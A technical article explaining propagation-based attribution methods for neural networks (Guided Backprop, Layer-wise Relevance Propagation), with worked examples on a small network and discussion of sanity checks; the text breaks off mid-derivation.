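# Propagation-based attribution: how splitting a network into components and mapping each one backward determines the explanation

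## What propagation-based attribution is, and how backpropagation serves as its model

Propagation-based attribution is a family of methods that explain a single prediction of a neural network. Each method starts from the network's output, for example the score for the class "horse" in an image classifier, and carries a quantity backward through the network until every input feature has been assigned a value. Guided Backprop, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Deep Taylor Decomposition belong to this family. They carry back different quantities, but all three have the same structure as backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivatives used in training.

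### Attributions for one prediction

Suppose a trained network computes a score f(x) from an input x with d features. An attribution for that prediction is a list of d numbers, each measuring how much one feature contributed to the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features. For an image, the features are pixels, and software usually displays the attribution as a heatmap.

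An attribution covers only one input. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish it from methods that show what a neuron has learned, methods that summarize a model's strategies over a whole dataset, and methods that point to representative training examples. Their standard example of its usefulness is a classifier that won the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition. The classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark in many of the horse photographs, which the organizers and participants overlooked for years. High accuracy on the test images hid the fault because those images had the watermark too, but a heatmap of a single image can expose it.

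### Querying the network or opening it

Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, sorts attribution methods by how they use the network. Query methods call only the function f or its gradient (the derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature), and most do this repeatedly with altered inputs. Propagation methods need access to the network's interior because they run a custom backward pass through its parts.

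Alber gives the cost of three query methods on an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

- Integrated Gradients picks a reference input, such as a black image, and follows the straight line from there to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the difference between input and reference. Alber's version takes 32 gradient evaluations.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the output for each covered image. Alber counts 3,136 evaluations, which assumes patches four pixels wide. His code listing uses patches of eight pixels, and those would need only 784.
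- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into segments, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The linear model's weights are the attribution. This takes 1,000 evaluations.

A propagation method needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compared the speed of one such method, LRP, with that of Integrated Gradients and occlusion on a GPU. For the image classifier VGG-16, LRP produced 204.1 explanations per second, Integrated Gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. For ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, the figures were 188.7, 8.7 and 4.0. The ratios depend on the settings, which were 25 evaluations for Integrated Gradients and a 32-pixel patch moved in steps of 16 pixels for occlusion. One LRP explanation took about three times as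 long as a plain forward pass.

Propagation methods are faster than occlusion but less general, because they require access to the network's layers and a suitable backward step for each one. Occlusion works on any network, even one behind an online service that returns only predictions.

Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input feature by the output's derivative with respect to that feature, is a borderline case. Computing the gradient takes a backward pass, but Alber counts it as a query method because the deep learning framework already provides the gradient and the method doesn't change anything within that pass.

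### Backpropagation as splitting and mapping

Alber uses ordinary backpropagation as the model for the whole propagation family. Take a function f(x) = u(v(x)), which first computes v from x and then u from v. Backpropagation splits f into the two parts u and v. It starts at the output with the number 1 and multiplies by the derivative of u with respect to v, which gives a score at v. It then multiplies that score by the derivative of v with respect to x, which gives the score at x:

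df/dx = (du/dv) · (dv/dx)

When v and x are vectors, the derivatives are matrices, and the procedure stays the same.

In a simple neural network the parts are of two types. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs a₁, a₂, … and adds a constant to each sum:

zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to output k, and the constant bₖ is the bias. A convolutional layer, the main building block of image networks, is a linear layer whose weights repeat across the image. The other part is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

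Backpropagation applies a different step to each part of the network. At a linear layer, it gives input j the sum over all k of wⱼₖ times the score at zₖ. The bias does not affect this step because the derivative of a constant is zero. At a ReLU, backpropagation multiplies the score by 1 if z was positive in the forward pass and by 0 otherwise, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) spells out. The ReLU therefore acts as a mask that depends only on the forward pass.

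In many networks, some layers feed several later ones, and some combine the outputs of several earlier ones. Alber therefore treats a network as a directed acyclic graph, in which the nodes are layers, the arrows follow the computation, and no path leads back to its starting point. The backward pass visits the nodes in reverse order, so it processes each node only after all the nodes that use its output. If several nodes use the same output, the backward pass adds up the scores they send back for it.

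*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) describes the same calculation as a sum over paths. The derivative of the output with respect to an input equals the sum, over every path between them, of the product of the local derivatives along that path. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Backpropagation avoids listing them by merging paths wherever they meet, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

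### A small example network

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, z₃ = −2x₁ + x₂
- h = ReLU(z)
- y = −h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

For the input x = (2, 1), the linear layer gives z = (1, 3, −3). The ReLU turns this into h = (1, 3, 0), and the output is y = −1 + 6 + 0 = 5.

The backward pass starts with 1 at y. The output layer's weights give the scores (−1, 2, 1) at the hidden units. Only z₃ was negative, so the ReLU mask is (1, 1, 0), which leaves (−1, 2, 0). The first layer's weights then distribute these scores over the inputs.

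| Hidden unit | z | h | Score at h | Score at z | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | | 1 | 3 |

The gradient is (1, 3). Gradient × Input multiplies it by (2, 1) and gives (2, 3), which sums to the output, 5.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input. Here, a small increase in x₂ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₁. Gradient × Input instead divides up the output itself, assigning 2 of the 5 units to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Samek, Binder and colleagues make this distinction for images, where a derivative indicates what change would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than what in the picture is already evidence for a car.

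Gradient × Input sums to 5, the same as the output, because the network has no biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that this equality holds for every ReLU network without biases. The output of such a network scales with its input, so doubling x doubles f(x). Biases break the equality. If z₂ had a bias of 1, then h₂ would be 4 and the output 7, but the gradient would stay at (1, 3) and Gradient × Input would still sum to 5. The missing 2 is the bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. Any method that distributes the whole output over the inputs has to include that amount in their scores.

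Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the two readings conflict in general. A pure measure of sensitivity should not change with x within a region where the network is linear. A complete account of the output should let a reader recover f(x) from the scores and the input. No attribution with one number per input feature can do both for every piecewise linear function, because a linear function of d inputs has d weights and a bias, and the attribution has only d numbers.

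On the example network, several query methods agree with Gradient × Input. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 2, so occlusion gives (2, 3). Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0) also gives (2, 3), because the ReLU mask stays the same along the line from the reference to x. Such agreement is rare in larger networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

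### From the gradient to a general scheme

Alber's definition of a propagation-based method has the same two steps as backpropagation, but the details of each step vary by method. Each method defines, explicitly or implicitly, how to split the network into components, called its decomposition, and how to map scores backward through each component. A component may be a single operation, a layer or a group of layers. The backward mapping, or rule, turns the scores at a component's output into scores at its input. In backpropagation, the rule is always multiplication by the derivative.

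A method with more than one rule also needs a way to decide which mapping each component receives. Alber calls this a condition, a test that the software applies to each component. The condition may check the component's type (whether a layer contains a ReLU, for example) or its place in the network (whether the layer is next to the input). Guided Backprop needs the first kind of test, since it changes the mapping at ReLUs and uses ordinary derivatives everywhere else. Deep Taylor needs both kinds, because its rule for the first layer depends on the range of the input data. Once every component has a mapping, the remaining work is the same for all methods. Alber puts this work into shared code called the propagation backend, on which the iNNvestigate software library builds.

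The gradient does not depend on how the network is split into components. The first linear layer of the example network and its ReLU can be treated as two components, as above, or merged into one. The merged component has the local derivatives (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) for its three outputs. Multiplying these by the scores −1, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives (1, 3) again. The chain rule guarantees this agreement for every split, so the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, calls this property implementation invariance.

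Once a method replaces the derivative with another rule, the chain rule no longer applies. Alber warns that different decompositions can then give different results for the same method, and that some methods do not fit some network structures at all. He lists the effect of the decomposition as an open research question. In practice, he recommends one node per layer, because dividing layers further into additions and products usually only complicates the implementation, though he allows merging neighboring layers into one node.

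Later work has confirmed that the methods have much in common. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) writes the gradient, Guided Backprop, a version of LRP and Deep Taylor as variants of one backpropagation formula that omits the biases. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) finds the same recursion from each neuron to its inputs in gradients, LRP and the rules for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It also argues that the field still presents these methods as separate recipes and lacks a common framework for comparing the calculations. Alber's scheme does not fill that gap by itself, because it describes only the form of a method, and a rule that returned random numbers would satisfy it as well as LRP does.

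### Testing an attribution by perturbation

The usual way to compare attributions is to remove features and measure how the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues set out the procedure for images. They rank small regions by attribution score, replace them one by one with random pixel values, starting from the top, and record how far the class score has fallen after each step. A faster fall means a better ranking. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first gives a second curve, which should fall slowly, and the area between the two curves is the score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) still measures faithfulness by a difference of this kind. In the example network, with zero as the replacement value, removing x₂ first takes the output from 5 to 2 to 0, and removing x₁ first takes it from 5 to 3 to 0. The curves differ by 1 at the middle point, an average gap of 1/3 over the three points. The gradient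 (1, 3) and Gradient × Input (2, 3) get the same score because both rank x₂ first and the test uses only the order of the features.

Researchers rely on such indirect tests because no agreed ground truth exists. As Samek, Montavon and colleagues point out, an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to write down the correct attribution. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for a linear model, the method that scores best depends on how the test removes a feature. Gradient × Input is among the optimal methods if the test replaces removed features with zeros, and the plain gradient is among them if the test adds uniform noise instead. The function 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5) shows why the two can differ. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, whereas noise of equal size changes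 the output three times as much through x₁ as through x₂.

Besides replacement values, the choice of evaluation criterion can also cause disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three accepted criteria. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the change in output under small or large perturbations, sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the top features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed. For each pair of criteria, they construct a case in which the two criteria rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They conclude that the choice of criterion is not neutral, and that evaluators have to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

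## Guided Backprop: one changed mapping at the ReLU

Guided Backprop differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU, where it also sets negative backward scores to zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which parts of an image activate a given unit in a classifier. Its maps are much sharper than gradient maps, and researchers soon used them to explain class scores. Most later work on the method is about whether these sharp maps still describe the network's decision.

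### From Deconvnet to Guided Backprop

The method grew out of Deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to trace the activity of one unit back to the pixels. They set all other activations in the unit's layer to zero and then repeated three steps down to the image:

- Unpooling reverses max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. The forward pass records the positions of these maxima, called switches, and the backward pass puts its values back there.
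- Rectification applies a ReLU to the backward values. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that forward activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either.
- Filtering applies the layer's filters in transposed form, which is also what backpropagation does at a linear layer.

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to inspect features and improve networks. Their pictures showed artifacts in the second layer of a leading classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and accuracy improved.

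Springenberg and colleagues were studying networks without max pooling, which therefore have no switches. Deconvnet produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers of such a network. Deconvnet and backpropagation differ mainly at the ReLU, so the researchers combined their two ways of handling it into Guided Backprop. This gave clean pictures with or without switches. They pointed out that neither Deconvnet nor Guided Backprop computes a true gradient.

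### Three mappings for the same component

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) write each of the three methods as a formula for the ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass, R the score arriving at its output in the backward pass, and T the score that the mapping passes to z. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

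- Gradient: T = 1[z > 0] · R
- Deconvnet: T = 1[R > 0] · R
- Guided Backprop: T = 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

The gradient uses a forward mask, Deconvnet uses a backward mask, and Guided Backprop uses both. In the example network with input (2, 1), the output layer passes the scores (−1, 2, 1) back to the hidden units, where the three formulas give these results.

| Hidden unit | z | R | T, gradient | T, Deconvnet | T, Guided Backprop |
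|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution (x₁, x₂) | | | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 2) |

Hidden unit 1 accounts for the difference between the gradient and Guided Backprop. This unit lowers the output, and x₂ lowers the unit's activation, so increasing x₂ raises the output through it. Guided Backprop drops this positive effect and the negative effect of x₁ through the same unit, so the score of x₂ falls from 3 to 2 and the score of x₁ rises from 1 to 2. Deconvnet also drops unit 1, but it sends a score through unit 3, which was inactive and contributed nothing to the output.

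*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) applies a variant of Guided Backprop to a network that detects how a photo is rotated, and describes the rule in terms of paths. A pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every partial derivative is positive. The path from x₂ through unit 1 has two negative derivatives, whose product is positive, so the path contributes to the gradient but not to the Guided Backprop score. A finished map can still contain negative numbers, because the method clips scores only at ReLUs and the first linear layer may have negative weights.

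Guided Backprop does not conserve the output score. Its two values sum to 4, and multiplying them by the input gives (4, 2), which sums to 6, but the output is 5. Doubling the input doubles the output to 10 but leaves the attribution at (2, 2). The value 2 for x₁ is therefore neither a share of the score nor the sensitivity to x₁, which is 1. The method also gives both inputs the same value, although setting x₂ to zero lowers the output more than setting x₁ to zero. It is not implementation invariant either, because its result depends on where the network has ReLUs.

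### Why the maps resemble the image

Nie and colleagues argue that Guided Backprop and Deconvnet largely reconstruct the input image. Their proof is for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful map should look like noise.

An image patch and the filters applied to it can be treated as vectors. The forward mask keeps only the filters whose dot product with the patch is positive, so each one points partly in the patch's direction. In an average over many such filters, the components in other directions cancel, and the result points in the direction of the patch. The backward pass weights each filter by its backward score. Guided Backprop has removed the negative scores, so the weighted average still points toward the patch. Adding up the results for all patches approximately recovers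 the image, whichever class the method starts from.

The recovery requires both masks. For the plain gradient, positive and negative backward scores are equally likely, so the filters cancel and leave noise. For Deconvnet, the filters point in all directions because no forward mask selects them, and they cancel as well. Max pooling changes the result for Deconvnet because its switches pass scores back only to the largest value in each region. That value usually belongs to an active unit, so the switches act as an approximate forward mask. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a random network, where Deconvnet produced noise without max pooling and a recognizable picture of a cat with it.

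Small filters also help, because the average converges with fewer filters when each one has fewer weights. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has weights for the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training changes the weights, and the proof no longer applies directly. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to VGG-16 in two steps. Trained filters in the early layers mostly detect edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map and the recovery is only partial. They also argue that all units in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same backward map. A different class then only reweights an average of nearly identical pictures. The evidence for this second step is a pair of similar weight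 histograms from two randomly chosen units. Similar histograms do not guarantee similar maps, so the claim about trained networks depends more on their experiments:

- For 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two random classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop and Deconvnet.
- They altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, and the other two maps hardly changed.
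- They loaded trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the Guided Backprop map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

The distance measurement is the weakest of these results. The gradient also scored high in a random VGG-16, where its maps are noise, so a large distance does not prove that a map contains information about the class. A small distance is more informative because it means the map is nearly the same for different classes.

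Adding a second class to the example network, with score −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, shows the loss. The gradient is (−1, 3) for this class and (1, 3) for the original output, so increasing x₁ now lowers the score. Guided Backprop gives (1, 1) for this class and (2, 2) for the original output. The classes differ in how strongly unit 1 counts against them, but the backward mask removes that unit from both maps, so the maps are identical after the usual rescaling for display.

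### The weight-randomization test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the same concern into a general test. An explanation of what a network has learned should change if random numbers replace the learned weights. In the cascading version, they randomized the network progressively from the output layer down to the input layer, comparing the new map with the original after each step. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact. They randomized their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, in 17 stages. Their similarity measures included rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images.

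Randomizing layers changed the gradient, but Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in Guided Backprop's maps on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomized. With Gradient × Input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests Guided Backprop on a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. For handwritten digits, the Guided Backprop map changed but still assigned positive scores to most of the digit. The paper compares the method to an edge detector, which produced similar pictures by highlighting contours without using any network.

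Part of the 2018 result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. With their own implementation, the maps did depend on early layers, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks. The 2018 finding about later layers still held: randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 left the map unchanged, although that layer determines the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues also compared the maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that failed their tests, including Guided Backprop, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

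### Objections to the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of evaluation. In a perturbation test that replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test ranks these two groups in the opposite order. Several of the paper's authors had helped develop LRP, and some versions of LRP also do badly under randomization, but their objections to the randomization test are mathematical and can be checked independently.

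One objection is that a method that returned random numbers would pass with an excellent score under SSIM, the similarity measure. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance between the two maps, and this factor is close to zero for unrelated noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

The other objection is to the randomization itself. If the lower layers keep their trained weights, a part of the image that has no effect on them cannot affect the output, so a faithful map should give that part a low score before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to dominate the next layer under random weights. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, the probability that the smaller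 activations contribute more to a positive sum is about 3 percent. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely alter the prediction, and the explanation should then barely change.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but should not rank methods that pass. This weakens the evidence for the gradient more than the evidence against Guided Backprop, because noise can make a poor method look sensitive to the weights but cannot explain why a map stays the same. The preserved lower layers also do not explain the class comparison by Sixt and colleagues, which changes only the output and leaves every weight in place.

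A method that only recovers the image can also do well on the blurring test. An ImageNet photo usually shows one main object, and blurring its contours lowers the score of the correct class even if the map would have marked the same contours for any other class. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network from scratch. In that test, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients both did worse than a random ranking.

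The outcome of the randomization test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), built images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained a separate network to recognize each. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label and differ from the map of a random network. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. But the test compares networks in which every layer was trained differently, and early layers can learn to ignore the irrelevant object. A method that depends mainly on early layers can therefore pass without being sensitive to the class scores of a single network.

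### Findings since 2025

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* extends the recovery theorem from Gaussian weights to any weight vectors that point in all directions with equal probability. This agreed with experiments on VGG-16, where weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian weights, and weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse.

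The same paper reports that the maps lose much of their content when most of the upper layers' weights are removed rather than randomized. Guided Backprop therefore does respond to some changes in the upper layers. Random weights have little effect on it because they still allow the averaging that reconstructs the image. The paper also disputes the role of large activations, because maps computed from only the largest 10 percent of activations in an upper layer looked the same as maps computed from the smallest 10 percent of the nonzero ones.

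One paper proposes reading a Guided Backprop map as the part of the input that the network uses, without treating its values as importance scores. To test this, the researchers fed the maps back into a ResNet-18 classifier as if they were images. When the network's decision stayed close to the original, the original prediction was more likely to be correct. The method can therefore be used to check predictions, but this does not make the map specific to a class.

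The 2018 test also remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to a new image classifier and treats the low similarity between the maps before and after randomization as evidence that the maps show what the model relies on. If Binder and colleagues are right, noisy maps would also produce low similarity. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still use Guided Backprop as their example of a modified backward rule that can fail sanity checks.

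### Networks without ReLUs

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. In a network without ReLUs, the condition in Alber's implementation for iNNvestigate matches no components, so every component keeps its derivative and the program returns the plain gradient labeled as Guided Backprop. Alber's code listing has no check that would warn the user. An implementer can add one by counting the layers that received the changed mapping and stopping the program if the count is zero.

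Extending the condition to the new functions also requires choosing whether to clip negative scores before or after multiplying by the derivative. The order makes no difference for ReLU, whose derivative is 0 or 1, but it matters for SiLU, whose derivative is slightly negative for strongly negative inputs. If SiLU replaces the ReLU in the example network, the plain gradient is about (1.42, 3.02). Clipping before the multiplication gives (2.35, 2.09), and clipping afterward gives (2.18, 2.18). The original definition covers only the ReLU, so it does not determine which of the two is Guided Backprop.

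## Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: sharing out the output score at each linear layer

The two scores that Guided Backprop gives for the example network sum to 4, although the output is 5. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) requires the scores to add up to the output. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its inputs, and continues until the input features hold the whole amount. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They call these shares relevance, and read positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

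The components in LRP are linear layers together with their activation functions. A neuron has the same relevance before and after its ReLU, so only the weighted sum needs a backward mapping. Bach and colleagues state that, in general, a neuron must compute some function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input. Max pooling meets this condition as a limiting case, but a product of two inputs does not, so the attention layers of transformers need their own rules.

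### What conservation requires and what it leaves open

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints instead of a single formula. Each neuron k sends a message Rⱼ←ₖ to each of its inputs j. The messages that k sends must add up to its relevance Rₖ, and the relevance Rⱼ of an input is the sum of the messages it receives. Adding up all messages between two layers, grouped by receiver or by sender, gives the same total:

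Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σₖ Rₖ

The total therefore stays equal to f(x) from the output down to the input, a property called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

Conservation alone does not make an attribution meaningful, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the output at the input (2, 1) is 1. A rule that splits this output in proportion to each term's absolute size gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third. The scores sum to the output, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The standard LRP rules avoid this at a single neuron by starting from each input's signed contribution.

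### Five rules for dividing a neuron's relevance

Input j contributes zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k, where aⱼ is the input's activation and wⱼₖ is the weight. The neuron's sum is zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ, where bₖ is the bias. A superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive numbers with zero. Each formula below gives the fraction of Rₖ that input j receives, and the sums in the denominators run over all inputs i of neuron k.

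- **LRP-0:** zⱼₖ / zₖ. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its signed contribution.
- **Epsilon rule:** zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)). The positive number ε keeps the fraction from exploding when zₖ is close to zero. A larger ε also weakens the messages from neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.
- **Alpha-beta rule:** α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. The inputs that raise the neuron share α times its relevance, and those that lower it share −β times its relevance.
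- **Gamma rule:** (zⱼₖ + γzⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ (zᵢₖ + γzᵢₖ⁺). The parameter γ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the rule favors positive contributions. At γ = 0 it is LRP-0.
- **z+ rule:** zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺. Only positive contributions count. The alpha-beta rule becomes the z+ rule at α = 1 and β = 0, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows. Deep Taylor Decomposition later supplied a derivation from Taylor expansions.

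Published versions of the last three rules treat biases differently, and the formulas here omit biases. The alpha-beta rule also has two sign conventions. The version above is from Montavon and colleagues' tutorial. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 becomes α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) prints the minus sign together with the condition α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, one of the settings it lists, that combination would triple a neuron's relevance instead of conserving it.

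### The rules on the example network

For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 3, 0) and the output weights are (−1, 2, 1). The contributions to the output are therefore −1, 6 and 0, which sum to 5. LRP-0 divides the relevance of 5 in these proportions, so the hidden units receive relevances of −1, 6 and 0.

Hidden unit 1 computes x₁ − x₂, so its inputs contribute 2 and −1 to a sum of 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. Unit 2 computes x₁ + x₂, with contributions 2 and 1, and its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. Unit 3 has no relevance to pass on. The totals are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The +1 that x₂ receives through unit 1 is the effect that Guided Backprop dropped.

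The gamma rule with γ = 1 doubles every positive contribution before dividing. At the output, the contributions become −1, 12 and 0, which sum to 11, so the hidden units receive 5 · (−1/11, 12/11, 0), or about (−0.45, 5.45, 0). At unit 1 the contributions become 4 and −1, which sum to 3, and at unit 2 they become 4 and 2. The inputs receive about −0.61 and 0.15 through unit 1 and 3.64 and 1.82 through unit 2. The z+ rule gives all of the 5 to unit 2 and splits it two to one between the first and second inputs.

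| Rule | Relevance of the hidden units | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−1, 6, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (−0.83, 5, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (−0.45, 5.45, 0) | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (−5, 10, 0) | 3.33 | 11.67 | 15 |
| z+ | (0, 5, 0) | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

The alpha-beta rule fails to conserve relevance here because unit 2 has no negative contributions. The second term of the formula is then 0 divided by 0, which becomes 0 in a program that adds a small stabilizing number to the denominator. Nothing offsets the factor α = 2, so unit 2 passes on 20 instead of 10. An implementation can use the z+ rule for such units, which restores the sum of 5, with −3.33 for x₁ and 8.33 for x₂.

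Conservation also has a matrix form. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write each layer's backward mapping as a matrix with one column per neuron, which lists the fractions of the neuron's relevance that its inputs receive. For LRP-0 in the first layer of the example, the columns are (2, −1), (2/3, 1/3) and (4/3, −1/3). Each column sums to 1, and so do the columns of any product of such matrices, so the total relevance stays the same through any number of layers. Checking the column sums would have revealed the fault in the alpha-beta rule at unit 2.

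### Biases and epsilon

The bias is part of zₖ but is not an input, so under LRP-0 it keeps a share for itself. Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the inputs:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

Suppose again that z₂ has a bias of 1, which raises h₂ to 4 and the output to 7. Unit 2 then has a relevance of 8. Its sum of 4 consists of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias, so the inputs receive 4 and 2, and the bias absorbs 2. The attribution is still (2, 3), which sums to 5, while the output is 7. If an active unit has a negative bias, its inputs receive more relevance than the unit had.

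An implementer can restore the total in several ways. Bach and colleagues suggest distributing the bias's share over the inputs, which gives (3, 4) if the shares are equal. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives about (3.33, 3.67). Both attributions sum to 7 but divide it differently between the features.

The epsilon rule loses relevance even without biases. Each neuron passes on the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1 in the example, this fraction is 5/6 at the output, 3/4 at unit 2 and 1/2 at unit 1. The loss is proportionally greatest at unit 1, where the contributions 2 and −1 partly cancel. An ε of 1 is far too large for sums this small. With ε = 0.01, the attribution stays close to (2, 3).

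### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

LRP-0 gives (2, 3) for the example network, exactly the result of Gradient × Input. Samek and colleagues prove that the two agree for every ReLU network without biases. The proof writes each relevance as the neuron's activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, so the factor is 1. Inserting this form into LRP-0 gives

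Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖcₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · cₖ

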